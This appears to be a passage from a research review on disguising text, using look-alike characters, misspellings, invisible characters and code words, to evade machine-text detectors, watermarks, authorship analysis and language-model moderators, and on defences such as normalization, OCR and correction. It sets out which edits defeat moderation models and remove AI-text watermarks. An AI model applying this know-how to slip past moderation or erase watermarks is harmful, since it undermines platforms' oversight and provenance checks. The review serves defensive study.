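The 59% probably reflects this classifier's greater tendency to label unfamiliar text "machine" more than it reflects progress since 2020. At its normal threshold, the classifier also flagged 76.3% of the formal human texts in the study, which were abstracts of scientific papers. If the 2020 classifier labeled unfamiliar text human and this one often labels it machine-written, the newer one will catch more altered texts without being any better at distinguishing machine text from human text. When the researchers raised the threshold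 until the classifier flagged none of the human abstracts, its recall on unaltered machine text dropped to 1.2%.

The levelling-off at 41% is harder to explain. At every rate, the average score nearly equals the share of texts caught (for example, 0.868 and 87% at a rate of 5%, and 0.590 and 59% at 20%), as one would expect if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. Apparently some texts flipped from one label to the other while the rest hardly moved, and all the flips had happened by a rate of 20%. If so, a slightly lower threshold would catch few of the missed texts. It is unknown why the other texts did not flip.

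The studies also differ in ways that make their percentages hard to compare. Wolff and Wolff reported results for the letters that worked best. The sample text they print has around 2,000 characters, so if it is typical, a rate of 1.5% meant about 30 replacements per text. In the 2026 test, a rate of 5% meant fewer than 15. The training data also differed. The newer classifier was trained on encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, forum posts and academic writing, with machine versions mostly by a model called Bloomz. The 2026 paper does not give the number of texts used in the look-alike test, and in a separate test it reports 30% evasion at the normal threshold without explaining the difference. A proper comparison would require running both classifiers on the same altered texts, including human-written ones. If the newer classifier also flagged 59% of the altered human texts, its result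 would be very little evidence that it can tell altered machine text from altered human text.

A larger comparison suggests that the software around a detector can matter more than the detector's design. *Hijacking Text Heritage* summarises RAID, a benchmark by Dugan and colleagues that tests detectors against eleven kinds of alteration, including misspellings, invisible spaces and look-alike characters. For the look-alike test, they replaced every character that had an indistinguishable double. The performance of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell by 0.3%, while that of the others fell by 40.6% on average. GPTZero probably lost so little because its software restores or discards the look-alikes before it computes a score.

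### Watermarks after a few typing errors

Zhang and colleagues tested five watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, on texts from two small open language models. They changed one character in each of a number of randomly chosen tokens, using typing errors, deletions, swaps, insertions and look-alikes. When they changed 10% of the tokens, or about 2% of the characters, between 8% and 82% of the texts fell below the detection threshold, depending on the watermark and the model. For SynthID, the figures were 14% and 18% on the two models. When they changed half the tokens, between 83% and 99.9% of the texts escaped detection.

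Much of the watermark survived the lighter edit. The paper also gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With 10% of the tokens changed, the average AUC was still 0.98. The texts that escaped detection did so mostly because the threshold was suited to intact watermarks. An operator could catch many of them by lowering it, but this would also produce more false positives. With half the tokens changed, the AUC was 0.69, and no threshold would have worked well.

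Designers have tried to make watermarks less sensitive to spelling. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) tested two new watermarks on text in which each character had a 5% chance of being replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, which would change almost a quarter of five-letter tokens. The paper claims that the new watermarks were detected at least as well as two older designs. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes a watermark that converts look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before computing its key from the text. In the paper's example, the score is 11.29 with 81 look-alikes in the text, while the score of a version that uses the raw tokens drops to 1.81.

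*Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (Li, 2026, a different Li from the TextBugger one) uses a detector that reads bytes instead of tokens. The model still generates tokens, but the detector deletes spaces and invisible characters before counting favoured bytes, so inserting invisible characters cannot change the score. A typing error that changes one byte can disturb at most two of the counted positions, because whether a byte is favoured depends only on that byte and the one before it.

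The measured benefit is modest. Li used a search program that could see the detector's scores and alter 5% of the words. On text from Qwen3-8B, this attack lowered the new watermark's AUC from 0.75 to 0.53 and an older token-based watermark's from 0.86 to 0.24. On text from Gemma 4, the new watermark did better, ending at 0.66. Li acknowledges that 0.53 is close to chance and that the new watermark was harder to detect than the older one even before the attack. When the program could alter 30% of the words, every watermark in the test failed.

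Li tested the same older type of watermark as Zhang and colleagues, who changed more of the text but found that the watermark kept an AUC above 0.99. They made their changes at random places, whereas Li's program searched for the most damaging ones. Li also used a weaker watermark setting. The number of characters changed is therefore a poor guide to how much of a watermark remains.

### Hiding who wrote it

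Authorship analysis software estimates who wrote a text, usually by comparing habits such as the frequency of common words with samples of known writing. *Hijacking Text Heritage*, motivated by privacy, tested whether look-alike characters disrupt this analysis too. The program it tested scored how likely a sentence was to come from a given author, and a score above 0.5 counted as a match. In an eight-word sentence, putting a look-alike in each of three words broke the match, but altering only one or two words did not. Altering more than half of the words made little further difference. It did not seem to matter whether the altered letters were vowels or consonants.

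The paper generalizes from this result to a rule that about 37.5% of the words need a look-alike, or 38 words in a text of 101. One eight-word sentence cannot support that rule. The figure is just three words out of eight, and the test could only move in steps of 12.5%. A longer text also contains far more evidence about its author, including any habits that survive in the unaltered words. The experiment does show that this kind of program can fail for the same reason as a hashtag counter. An analyst who noticed the foreign letters could change them back, or could treat them as a habit of the writer. Few people write that way, so a second text with the same letters would be a useful clue.

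### When the edit gives the writer away

An altered text can also stand out to the detector it was meant to fool. Erasing a watermark completely should leave an AUC of 0.5, because the text would then score like any other. Li's figure of 0.24 for the older watermark means that the altered texts usually scored lower than unmarked ones. With 30% of the words altered, its AUC was 0.000, so practically every altered text scored below every unmarked text. A detector that looked only for high scores would miss all of them, but one that also flagged unusually low scores would catch nearly all of them. (An attacker who expected this could stop earlier.)

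Wolff and Wolff found a similar overshoot in word probabilities. They had a small version of GPT-2 rank its predictions for each next word and recorded the actual word's rank. The average rank was 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text, and 371 for machine-written text with both vowels replaced.

A short program can find look-alike characters without statistics by listing every word that mixes two alphabets. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, checks for replaced characters as well as copied passages. According to Turnitin's *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report*, the software restores the original characters before it looks for matches, so the replacements do not affect the result, and it marks them in red for the instructor. A student who disguises a copied passage this way therefore risks both a match and a flag. The software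 also marks hidden text, such as white letters on a white background. SIUE's *Blackboard Ultra (Faculty)*, a guide for teachers at a university in Illinois, gives the example of a Hemingway paragraph with foreign characters, which looks normal on the page but receives many flags.

Turnitin says less about its separate detector of machine-written text. It describes a trained classifier, redesigned for English in October 2026, that scores each sentence and reports the percentage of sentences above a threshold. It says that this percentage and the one for copied text do not affect each other. It does not say whether the classifier receives the text before or after the software has swapped the characters back. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a list of changes to the classifier, records that since August 2025 it has also looked for signs of "bypasser" tools, which rework machine-written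 text to avoid detection. The company won't name the tools it recognises. These descriptions don't show how the classifier handles look-alikes, so an outsider would have to test it.

For a student, a flag for replaced characters may be more dangerous than the machine-writing score. Turnitin tells instructors not to treat the score as sufficient grounds for action. It aims to keep false positives below 1% of human-written documents, and it hides scores under 20% because they are less reliable. A student can reasonably say that the score is wrong, but would find it much harder to explain a Cyrillic letter in the middle of 60 English words. UC San Diego Extended Studies tells its instructors that replacing characters in this way is unacceptable and that they should raise it with the student.

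Some flags have innocent causes. The University of Reading's *Turnitin* guide mentions unusual formatting and students' own fonts. Oxford Brookes University's *What are Turnitin flags in Feedback Studio* reports that the hidden-text flag misfired in the university's own tests. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific articles contain many Greek letters, which a crude check would mistake for disguised Latin letters. Turnitin says that a flag does not necessarily indicate a problem. A letter's position usually helps to distinguish normal use from a disguise, since a Greek letter might normally stand alone in an equation but would not appear inside the word "however".

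Misspellings leave no such trace. When Wolff and Wolff replaced 5% of the words in their texts with common misspellings, the detector's recall fell from 97.44% to 22.68%. They expected misspellings to be much harder to defend against than look-alikes, though a teacher is likely to notice an essay with one word in twenty misspelled.

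## Language models as moderators, and the limit set by readability

People can usually read text full of typing errors, and large language models often can too. An operator can use such a model as a classifier by giving it the platform's rules and a post and asking whether the post breaks them. If the model recognizes a misspelled insult, the misspelling no longer hides it. Current models do this well for ordinary English misspellings, but much less well when a writer mixes scripts or replaces the word altogether. The larger models are also expensive to run on every post.

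### How a model recovers a damaged word

A language model can use both the remaining letters and the nearby words to identify a misspelled word. In "It was raining, so she opened her umbrlla", the last word is missing only one of its eight letters, and few other words would fit. The tokenizer splits the misspelling into unfamiliar fragments, but each of the model's many layers then updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. Over these layers, the last fragment's vector can come to resemble the vector of the intact word.

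Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, measured this in three of Meta's Llama models. They scrambled the inner letters of long words such as "relationship" and compared the vector for the scrambled word's last fragment with that of the intact word. The two vectors were unrelated at the start. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, they became nearly identical by the final layer, but when all were scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, the similarity for badly scrambled words fell again in the later layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model had reinterpreted the words as something unrelated.

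They also blanked out the surrounding words, up to the whole sentence, and this made surprisingly little difference. The model recovered the words almost entirely from their remaining letters, so the usual explanation, that it guesses a word from context, is incomplete. However, the test words were easier to recover this way because each had at least ten letters and kept its first and last. A short insult has far fewer letters to spare, and a code word keeps none of the original word's letters, so the model would have to rely on context. A five-word post offers little context, and heavy editing also damages the neighbouring words.

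The model also needs to know the language. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives exam results for two models the company built for moderation. At its highest effort setting, the larger model answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI points out that the exam doesn't measure moderation, but a model with weaker Yoruba is probably also worse at restoring misspelled Yoruba words.

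*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that GPT-4, on average, tolerated misspellings almost as well as humans do. But an average can hide changes in individual answers. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, lists school science questions that models answered correctly until someone doubled a space or made a typing error. Swapping commonly confused words changed around fifty answers per model, but each model's overall score stayed almost the same because new mistakes and lucky corrections cancelled out. A language model used as a moderator could likewise keep the same accuracy after an edit while changing its decisions on many individual posts.

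### Misspellings against code words

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of misspellings with other disguises. "Algospeak" is wording chosen so that people will understand it and moderation software won't. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They checked that GPT-4o classified each sentence as misinformation and had it list the six words that most influenced its classification. One researcher then altered those words by hand, starting with the most influential.

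They altered words in seven ways: misspelling them as non-words, misspelling them as other real words, respelling them by sound, abbreviating them, replacing them with emojis, paraphrasing them, or replacing them with code words. They applied each method at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, with each level altering roughly one more word than the last. This produced 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 items. Seven models judged every item three times, and the majority verdict counted.

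GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the highest level when words were misspelled as non-words. When code words were used instead, it missed 80% of the sentences at level four. The difference fits what Wei and colleagues found, because a misspelling keeps most of the word's form, while a code word discards it. The usual swaps of letters for digits and symbols are also well known, so they probably appear many times in a model's training data.

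The model can also miss code words because they change what the sentence literally says. Once unrelated words replace "brain" and "oxygen", the sentence no longer makes a false claim to anyone who doesn't know the code, so it is reasonable to classify it as harmless.

The misspellings in this study used ordinary letters, digits and symbols, so GPT-4o-mini's good result doesn't show that it could handle Cyrillic look-alikes or invisible characters. The study also used only 20 sentences for each method and level, so 80% means 16 sentences. All the sentences were in English and on one subject, and they repeated well-known claims, which a model may recognise from a few surviving words.

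### The point where readers lose the meaning

A writer can always evade a filter by making a post unintelligible, but then nobody understands it. Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off with two falling curves, one for the share of posts that the detector flags and one for the share that readers understand. Both have the same form:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − d₀)))

Here d is the number of altered words, d₀ is the number at which the share falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini's detection of code words, the fitted values are k = 1.48 and d₀ = 2.71. The curve then gives 93% flagged with one code word, 74% with two, 39% with three and 13% with four. (An appendix to the paper prints 3.7 instead of 2.7. With the same k, that would mean 39% flagged at level four, which does not fit the reported 20%, so 2.7 is probably right.)

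The steeply falling curve fits badly for misspellings that form non-words, probably because the detection rate hardly fell. The paper interprets the poor fit as highly variable detection, but its error figures suggest that the rate stayed within about five percentage points of its average at most levels.

The researchers call the halfway point on the readers' curve Majority Understandable Modulation. Beyond it, most recipients can no longer understand most of the writer's meaning. Its position depends on what the writer and readers both know, so a group that has used a code for years can understand much heavier use of it than a stranger can. A writer who wants a large audience should stop just short of this point, which works only if the detector has already failed by then.

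Models also stood in for the readers. Each model had to restore the altered words, and an answer counted if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The halfway points for GPT-4o-mini, in altered words per sentence, were:

| Method | Detection falls below half | Restoration falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Misspelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
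| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Respelling by sound | 5.2 (beyond the tested range) | not reached |
| Misspelling as a non-word | not reached | not reached |

If human readers were like GPT-4o-mini, almost none of these methods would help the writer. The only exception is misspelling words as other real words. With between 4.2 and 4.6 words changed, the detector usually misses the sentence and the reader usually understands it, but that range is too narrow to trust with so few sentences. With one code word, the model restored the original 40% of the time and, judging by the curve, failed to flag about 7% of the sentences. If those two results were independent, only about 3% of such posts would be both missed and understood. Readers who already knew the code would understand every missed post, and with four code words the model would miss 80% of posts. Nearly all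 of the difference comes from the readers' shared knowledge, which can't be measured using a model with no connection to the group.

The paraphrase figure of 0.76 is probably a poor measure of readability, because someone can understand a paraphrase perfectly without being able to recite the original words. The restoration figures for other models also look unreliable. Five of the seven for the Mistral model match those for the Qwen model to four decimal places, which suggests an error, and a few of the halfway points are negative.

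Studies with human readers suggest that evading a model requires less loss of readability than the curves imply. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) collected people's judgements of visually altered words and found that the legible ones lowered models' performance more than the best-known attacks of the time. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the layout of text rather than its spelling. Over 86% of human readers recognised harmful messages that thirteen moderation systems caught less than 1% of the time.

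### Chinese characters, taken apart and rebuilt

Writers can alter Chinese text in many ways and keep it readable, because many characters consist of smaller parts. The character for "add", for example, combines those for "strength" and "mouth". *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters Chinese posts in two ways. Decomposition writes the parts of a character side by side. Cross-script substitution replaces parts with similar shapes from other scripts, such as Japanese letters.

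Twelve models sorted 980 posts into four categories: hostile to a group, abusive towards a person, harmless, and too unclear to judge without context. The researchers marked the words that each label depended on, such as an insult, and altered only those words, only the rest of the post, or both. In a stricter set of 157 posts, the decisive words and the rest of the post had the same number of replaceable characters. The models received the posts as text, and those that could process images also received them as images.

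Over 176,916 comparisons between an original post and its altered version, the models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original. Accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points because some wrong decisions became right, as in Tran's results. The scores for each category imply that the models agreed with the reference labels on about 50 of every 100 original posts. After the alteration, they disagreed on about 12 of those and agreed on about 7 others. The share of harmful posts missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other posts wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7.

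Agreement of 50% on unaltered text is low, but the labels were difficult to assign. Two human annotators had an agreement score of only 0.333, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before the researchers settled the annotators' differences. How many decisions stayed the same after the text was altered is therefore a better measure of the damage than accuracy.

Altering only the decisive words left 77.3% of the correct decisions in place, compared with 81.6% for altering only the rest and 68.3% for altering both. This would be expected if the verdict depends mainly on a few words, since an unaltered insult is still an insult when the words around it are written strangely. Heavier editing of the decisive words explains little of the difference in lost accuracy, which shrank only from 2.0 to 1.8 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of characters changed. False alarms hardly depended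 on where the edits were, so unusual writing anywhere in a post seems to make some models more likely to flag it.

On the stricter set, with an ordinary prompt and text input, models kept 83.6% of their correct decisions after decomposition and 76.2% after cross-script substitution. With image input, they kept 78.1% after decomposition and 80.7% after substitution. Decomposition still gives a text model Chinese characters, often ones related to the original. A Japanese letter just looks like the part it replaces, and only an image preserves that resemblance.

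People do not have this difficulty. Two annotators identified the original character in 99.1% of cases, including every cross-script form, and when they preferred one of the two styles, they chose cross-script 148 times out of 168. However, the researchers had picked the forms by hand to be recognisable, and the percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms tested for recognition were cross-script. The annotators also saw single characters, not whole posts. Still, the style they preferred degraded text models' performance more, which is the opposite of the trade-off that Fillies and colleagues describe.

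### What better models repair

Recent language models do not yet handle these changes consistently. SinoGlyphBench includes several models from 2026, and their results on the stricter set differ widely. The table shows the share of correct decisions that some of them kept when the researchers altered every replaceable character. For the last column, the researchers also warned the model that the text might be disguised.

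| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script | Cross-script, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% |

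Gemini 3.1 Pro almost solves the problem, so nothing about language models makes it insoluble. But GPT-5.5, which did best of all on the original posts, lost a third of its correct decisions, or about 37 of 111. Within a company's range the larger model usually did better, but the differences between companies were greater. That points to something in the training data or the tokenizer more than to general ability, though the study can't tell which. (Each percentage rests on roughly a hundred posts, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

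The warning helped GPT-5.4 mini a great deal and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not at all. Averaged over the models and the three choices of what to alter, it added only 1.4 points for cross-script text. Before giving a label, the models had to write down what they saw and what they thought it meant. In about a third of cases, both answers were close enough but the label was still wrong. In about 15%, by subtraction, the label was right although the model had misread the text or failed to restore it. So a model can flag a post that it hasn't understood, perhaps because enough intact words remain.

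Stronger models may not be better at catching code words. In the study by Fillies and colleagues, when misspellings formed non-words, the fitted detection rates stayed above half at every level for six of the seven models, and fell below half only at the highest level for the seventh, a Qwen model. With code words, the strongest and newest models were among the first to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast missed half the sentences after about 1.7 code words, GPT-4o after 2.0, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after 2.7. Perhaps the stronger models read the altered sentence more literally and correctly saw that it no longer made the false claim, while the small model may have reacted to the remaining words about masks. Seven models and 20 sentences are too few to establish a trend, and more capable models have appeared since. But a model that reads better doesn't necessarily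 assume a hidden meaning, and a moderator that assumed one in every odd sentence would flag many jokes.

### The price of reading every post

Platforms have to weigh accuracy against cost and delay. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) priced the moderation of 1,000-byte messages on the Ethereum blockchain. One message cost $0.0000347 with Gemma 3 27B, $0.00069 with GPT-4.1 and $0.00445 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also took more than six seconds. A platform with 100 million such messages a day would pay about $3,500, $69,000 or $445,000 a day, depending on the model. These 2025 prices appear to cover little beyond the message itself, so a long set of rules would raise them.

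Language models are cheaper than human moderators, but their main competitor is the small classifier. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models on videos that advertisers might not want to appear beside. Every model was much cheaper than human review, and the compact models were cheaper still with no loss of accuracy. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems on clearly harmful and clearly harmless text. The best specialised classifiers detected as much as the best general models, at 93% to 96%, and the specialised group typically ran about five times faster. Cost depended more on how an operator hosted the system than on its type. That part of the test included no disguised spelling, so it shows why an operator would choose a small classifier but not how well the classifier would handle altered text.

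Published designs therefore tend to combine the two. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that its reasoning moderator is hard to scale to all of a platform's content, so in some areas the company first runs small, fast classifiers to decide what the larger model should review. Even so, the reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also outperform the reasoning model. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for videos, in which a router passes only the risky ones to the large model. *GMP* (2026) suggests that efficient models can handle most routine traffic, because frontier models may be too expensive and slow for real-time use. *CoPE* (2025) instead offers a moderation model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run without a high-end graphics processor.

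At the 2025 prices, checking a million messages with GPT-4.1 would cost $690, while a two-stage system that checks them all with Gemma and passes 5% to GPT-4.1 would cost about $69. But the large model never receives the posts that the first stage does not flag, so an altered spelling can still work on a platform whose large model could recognise it. Suppose 100 abusive posts contain altered spellings, the first stage passes on 40 of them, and the large model recognises 38 of those. The system's recall is then 38%, although the large model recognises 95% of the posts it receives. An operator can lower the first threshold to pass on more posts, and OpenAI says its small classifiers are set for high recall, but every extra post passed on adds to the cost.

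Where a capable model reads every post, writers have a reason to switch from misspellings to code words. Fillies and colleagues think that a move towards more formal codes helps moderators, because writers must invent a vocabulary and teach it to their audience, and newcomers won't understand it. That is plausible for writers who want to reach millions of strangers, but the argument is weaker when a group's members already know the words. In the researchers' results, code words evaded detection with fewer changes than any other method.

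However, a code word is hard to keep from the operator once a large audience has learned it. OpenAI's moderation models take their rules as written text, so an operator could add a newly discovered code word without retraining them. Teaching the model through examples is slower. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that choosing new examples for each post raised one model's response time from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds, with little or no improvement over the best written instructions. The small classifier at the front can't take written rules, so it may keep letting the code word through until someone retrains it.

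## Repairing the text and hardening the model

The small classifiers at the front of a moderation system can rarely recognize oddly spelled words, so an operator has good reason to restore the usual spelling before classifying a post. Some edits are easy to reverse and others are nearly impossible, and most methods also change some text that nobody disguised. The alternative is to leave the text alone and build a classifier that is less affected by odd spellings.

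### Standard forms and the table of look-alikes

Unicode often has several ways to write the same thing. The letters "fi" can be two characters or a single joined one, and a 5 can be an ordinary digit or a small raised one. A conversion called NFKC replaces each variant with its plain equivalent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) explains that NFKC does this only for variants of the same abstract character. The Cyrillic a is a different character from the Latin a, so NFKC leaves it in place.

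To restore the original text, software needs a list of characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with its security standard, UTS #39. It maps each listed character to a prototype, the character or characters that represent that shape. For example, the prototype of the Cyrillic a is the Latin a.

Suppose someone writes "first planet" with a joined fi, a Cyrillic a, and an invisible non-joiner between the n and the e:

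| Stage | Start of "first" | The a in "planet" | Between n and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | one joined character, U+FB01 | Cyrillic, U+0430 | invisible, U+200C |
| After NFKC | f and i, U+0066 and U+0069 | Cyrillic, U+0430 | invisible, U+200C |
| After UTS #39 | f and i, U+0066 and U+0069 | Latin, U+0061 | nothing |

The Unicode Consortium calls the result in the last row a skeleton. To compute it, software first puts the characters in the order in which a screen would show them, which undoes the reordering trick. It then splits accented letters into a letter and an accent, deletes characters that normally show nothing, replaces the rest with their prototypes, and splits any accented letters again. Letters hidden with backspaces need a separate step. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few real inputs contain backspace characters, so software could carry out the deletions or raise a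 warning.

A hashtag counter that compares skeletons instead of raw tags will count both spellings of "#planet" together. Skeletons are less suitable for a classifier because they also change ordinary text. The digit 1 becomes an l, and m becomes r and n, so "moon 1" turns into "rnoon l", which was not in the classifier's training data. The Consortium intends skeletons only for comparing strings, and warns that they can change from one version of Unicode to the next. The developer paultendo writes in *confusable detection without nfkc* that at least one program leaves out the rule for m to reduce false positives. An operator could go further and apply only the entries that map characters from another alphabet to Latin, and only in words that mix the two.

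Using NFKC and the table together takes some care because they disagree on 31 characters, as paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is a bold mathematical capital I, which NFKC turns into an ordinary I based on its meaning, while the table turns it into a small l based on its appearance. If the software also converts everything to lower case after NFKC, the character becomes "i" through NFKC but "l" through the table.

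### How much mapping helps on real posts

Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, collected real tweets containing look-alike characters. They took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, and searched Twitter for the altered words. They found 90,788 different tweets from 2009 to 2022, posted by 31,878 accounts. The tweets contained an average of almost 17 non-Latin characters, and about 83% of those characters were Cyrillic look-alikes of Latin letters.

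Two people labelled 700 of the tweets, chosen at random, and judged 40% to be hate speech. The researchers ran seven existing classifiers on the original text, a version with only the Cyrillic look-alikes replaced, and a version with every look-alike replaced. They found no tool that could make the last version automatically, so they made it by hand. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

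| Text | Range of F1 | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 to 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Cyrillic doubles replaced | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All look-alikes replaced | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.65 |

A short list for one alphabet thus produced about 85% of the gain. Such a list would probably do less elsewhere, because the researchers found these tweets by searching for Cyrillic letters.

The scores after repair are still low. The best classifier reached an F1 of only 0.71, while flagging every tweet would give 0.57, since 40% of the sample was hate speech. The scores are low partly because 98% of the tweets were offensive in some way, so the classifiers had to tell hateful swearing from other swearing, which is hard with any spelling. The sample also contains almost no ordinary posts, so it can't be used to measure how often repairing the text would lead to false positives on them.

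The table leaves some disguises in place. The most common non-Cyrillic look-alike in the tweets was í, which occurred 26,246 times. The skeleton splits it into an i and an accent but keeps the accent, so the result still differs from a plain i. Deleting the accents would fix that but would also turn the Spanish word año ("year") into ano ("anus"). Ordinary misspellings and code words pass through all these steps unchanged.

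### Whom the cleaning harms

The simplest cleaner keeps the letters, digits and punctuation of a standard English keyboard and deletes everything else. This removes look-alikes and invisible characters, but leaves gaps in the words where the look-alikes were. It also deletes every word of a post in Persian or Hindi, and turns the names Søren and Łukasz into "Sren" and "ukasz".

Gentler cleaners that delete only invisible characters also do harm. Persian can need one such character, the non-joiner, to distinguish two words. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without its non-joiner, and removing the joiner from "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala changes the first word's appearance unacceptably. Many emoji also depend on joiners. The woman astronaut emoji is encoded as a woman, a joiner and a rocket, and without the joiner the screen shows a woman next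 to a rocket.

Stripping accents damages Hindi text more than Spanish. Hindi writes most vowels inside a word as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as combining marks, like accents stored as separate characters. A program that strips all combining marks reduces हिन्दी, the word "Hindi", to the letters for h, n and d.

The look-alike table can also turn innocent words in other alphabets into English ones. Russian сор means "litter", but its skeleton is the English word "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that checking for strings that have a look-alike in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate ones. Looking for words that mix alphabets is more precise, but it flags names such as "Toys-Я-Us" and misses words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

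NFKC also damages legitimate text, mainly formulas. It turns 2⁵ into 25 and 1¼ into 11/4. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text and recommends a milder form, NFC, for general use. NFC only standardizes things like whether an accented letter is one character or two, so it does almost nothing against disguises.

An operator can avoid some of this harm by publishing the post as written and giving the cleaned copy only to the classifier. The remaining risk is then a wrong decision. The operator can also choose the cleaning by language and keep joiners in Persian, but the software that recognises the language can make mistakes. Twitter labelled 60.5% of the 700 tweets in Cooper and colleagues' sample as Czech and 21% as English, although the annotators found that 92% were English. A user could therefore cause the operator to choose the wrong cleaning by making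 the same edits that the cleaning was supposed to remove.

### Drawing the text and reading it back

An operator can render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), which avoids having to list every character that might cause errors. The classifier then receives roughly what a person would see. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, and where letters are reordered or deleted, the OCR output matches what the screen shows. This method can be added in front of an existing classifier without retraining it.

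Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defense for an English-to-French translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each kind of hidden edit. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It did worse as the number of look-alikes grew because it misread them more often than normal letters.

The reading program also made mistakes on unaltered sentences, which lowered the translation model's normal BLEU score by 6.2%. In translation, almost any wrong letter can spoil a word of the output. An abuse classifier might lose less, but the study didn't measure that. The researchers had also trained the reading program on the one font they used for drawing, so a program without that training would probably make more errors. Drawing and reading every post on a large platform would also take extra computation, and the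 researchers accept that this may be too much for some uses.

The method can't help with misspellings or code words, since the image shows them exactly as the writer typed them.

### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector deals with edits that a reader can see. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton put a small neural network in front of a classifier to guess each intended word. The network receives the word's first letter, last letter and unordered inner letters, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. It also uses the neighbouring words. They trained it on words with random insertions, deletions, swaps and replacements of a letter with one from a nearby key.

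The classifier was BERT, an early language model, trained here to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One well-chosen character edit per review lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Putting the corrector in front of it raised accuracy under attack to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. The corrector worked better than ordinary spell checkers or training the classifier on misspelled reviews. However, the attacks changed only inner letters, which suits a corrector that relies on the first and last letters of each word.

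They also found that the corrector with the fewest errors didn't always give the best protection. Protection also depends on how many different outputs an attacker can get by misspelling a word. If a corrector turns the misspellings of "dreadful" into ten different wrong words, the attacker can pick the one that helps most. A corrector that replaces every word it can't recognise with the same neutral word leaves the attacker only that one option, but the classifier loses the original word.

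A corrector trained on standard English is likely to work badly for people who write differently. It may change surnames, dialect or slang into the nearest dictionary word, which could be an insult. It can also change abuse into harmless words, as phone keyboards do when they turn a swear word into "ducking", so an abuse filter needs a corrector whose vocabulary includes abusive words.

### Asking a language model to restore the text

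Language models cover far more words and contexts than a small corrector. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could restore altered text. In the direct method, they prompted the model to replace non-Latin characters with the right Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model filled in the blanks. The indirect method needs no knowledge of look-alikes, but it discards their shapes, and it leaves the model no letters to work from when every letter in a word is a look-alike.

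They took 2,433 altered spellings from the 2023 tweets and inserted them into other tweets, so they knew the original of each. They also tested the restorers on the 700 real tweets, which people had restored by hand. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the restored text and the correct text, which is 1 when the two match perfectly.

| Restoration | Tweets altered by program | Real tweets |
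|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, blanks | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, blanks | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
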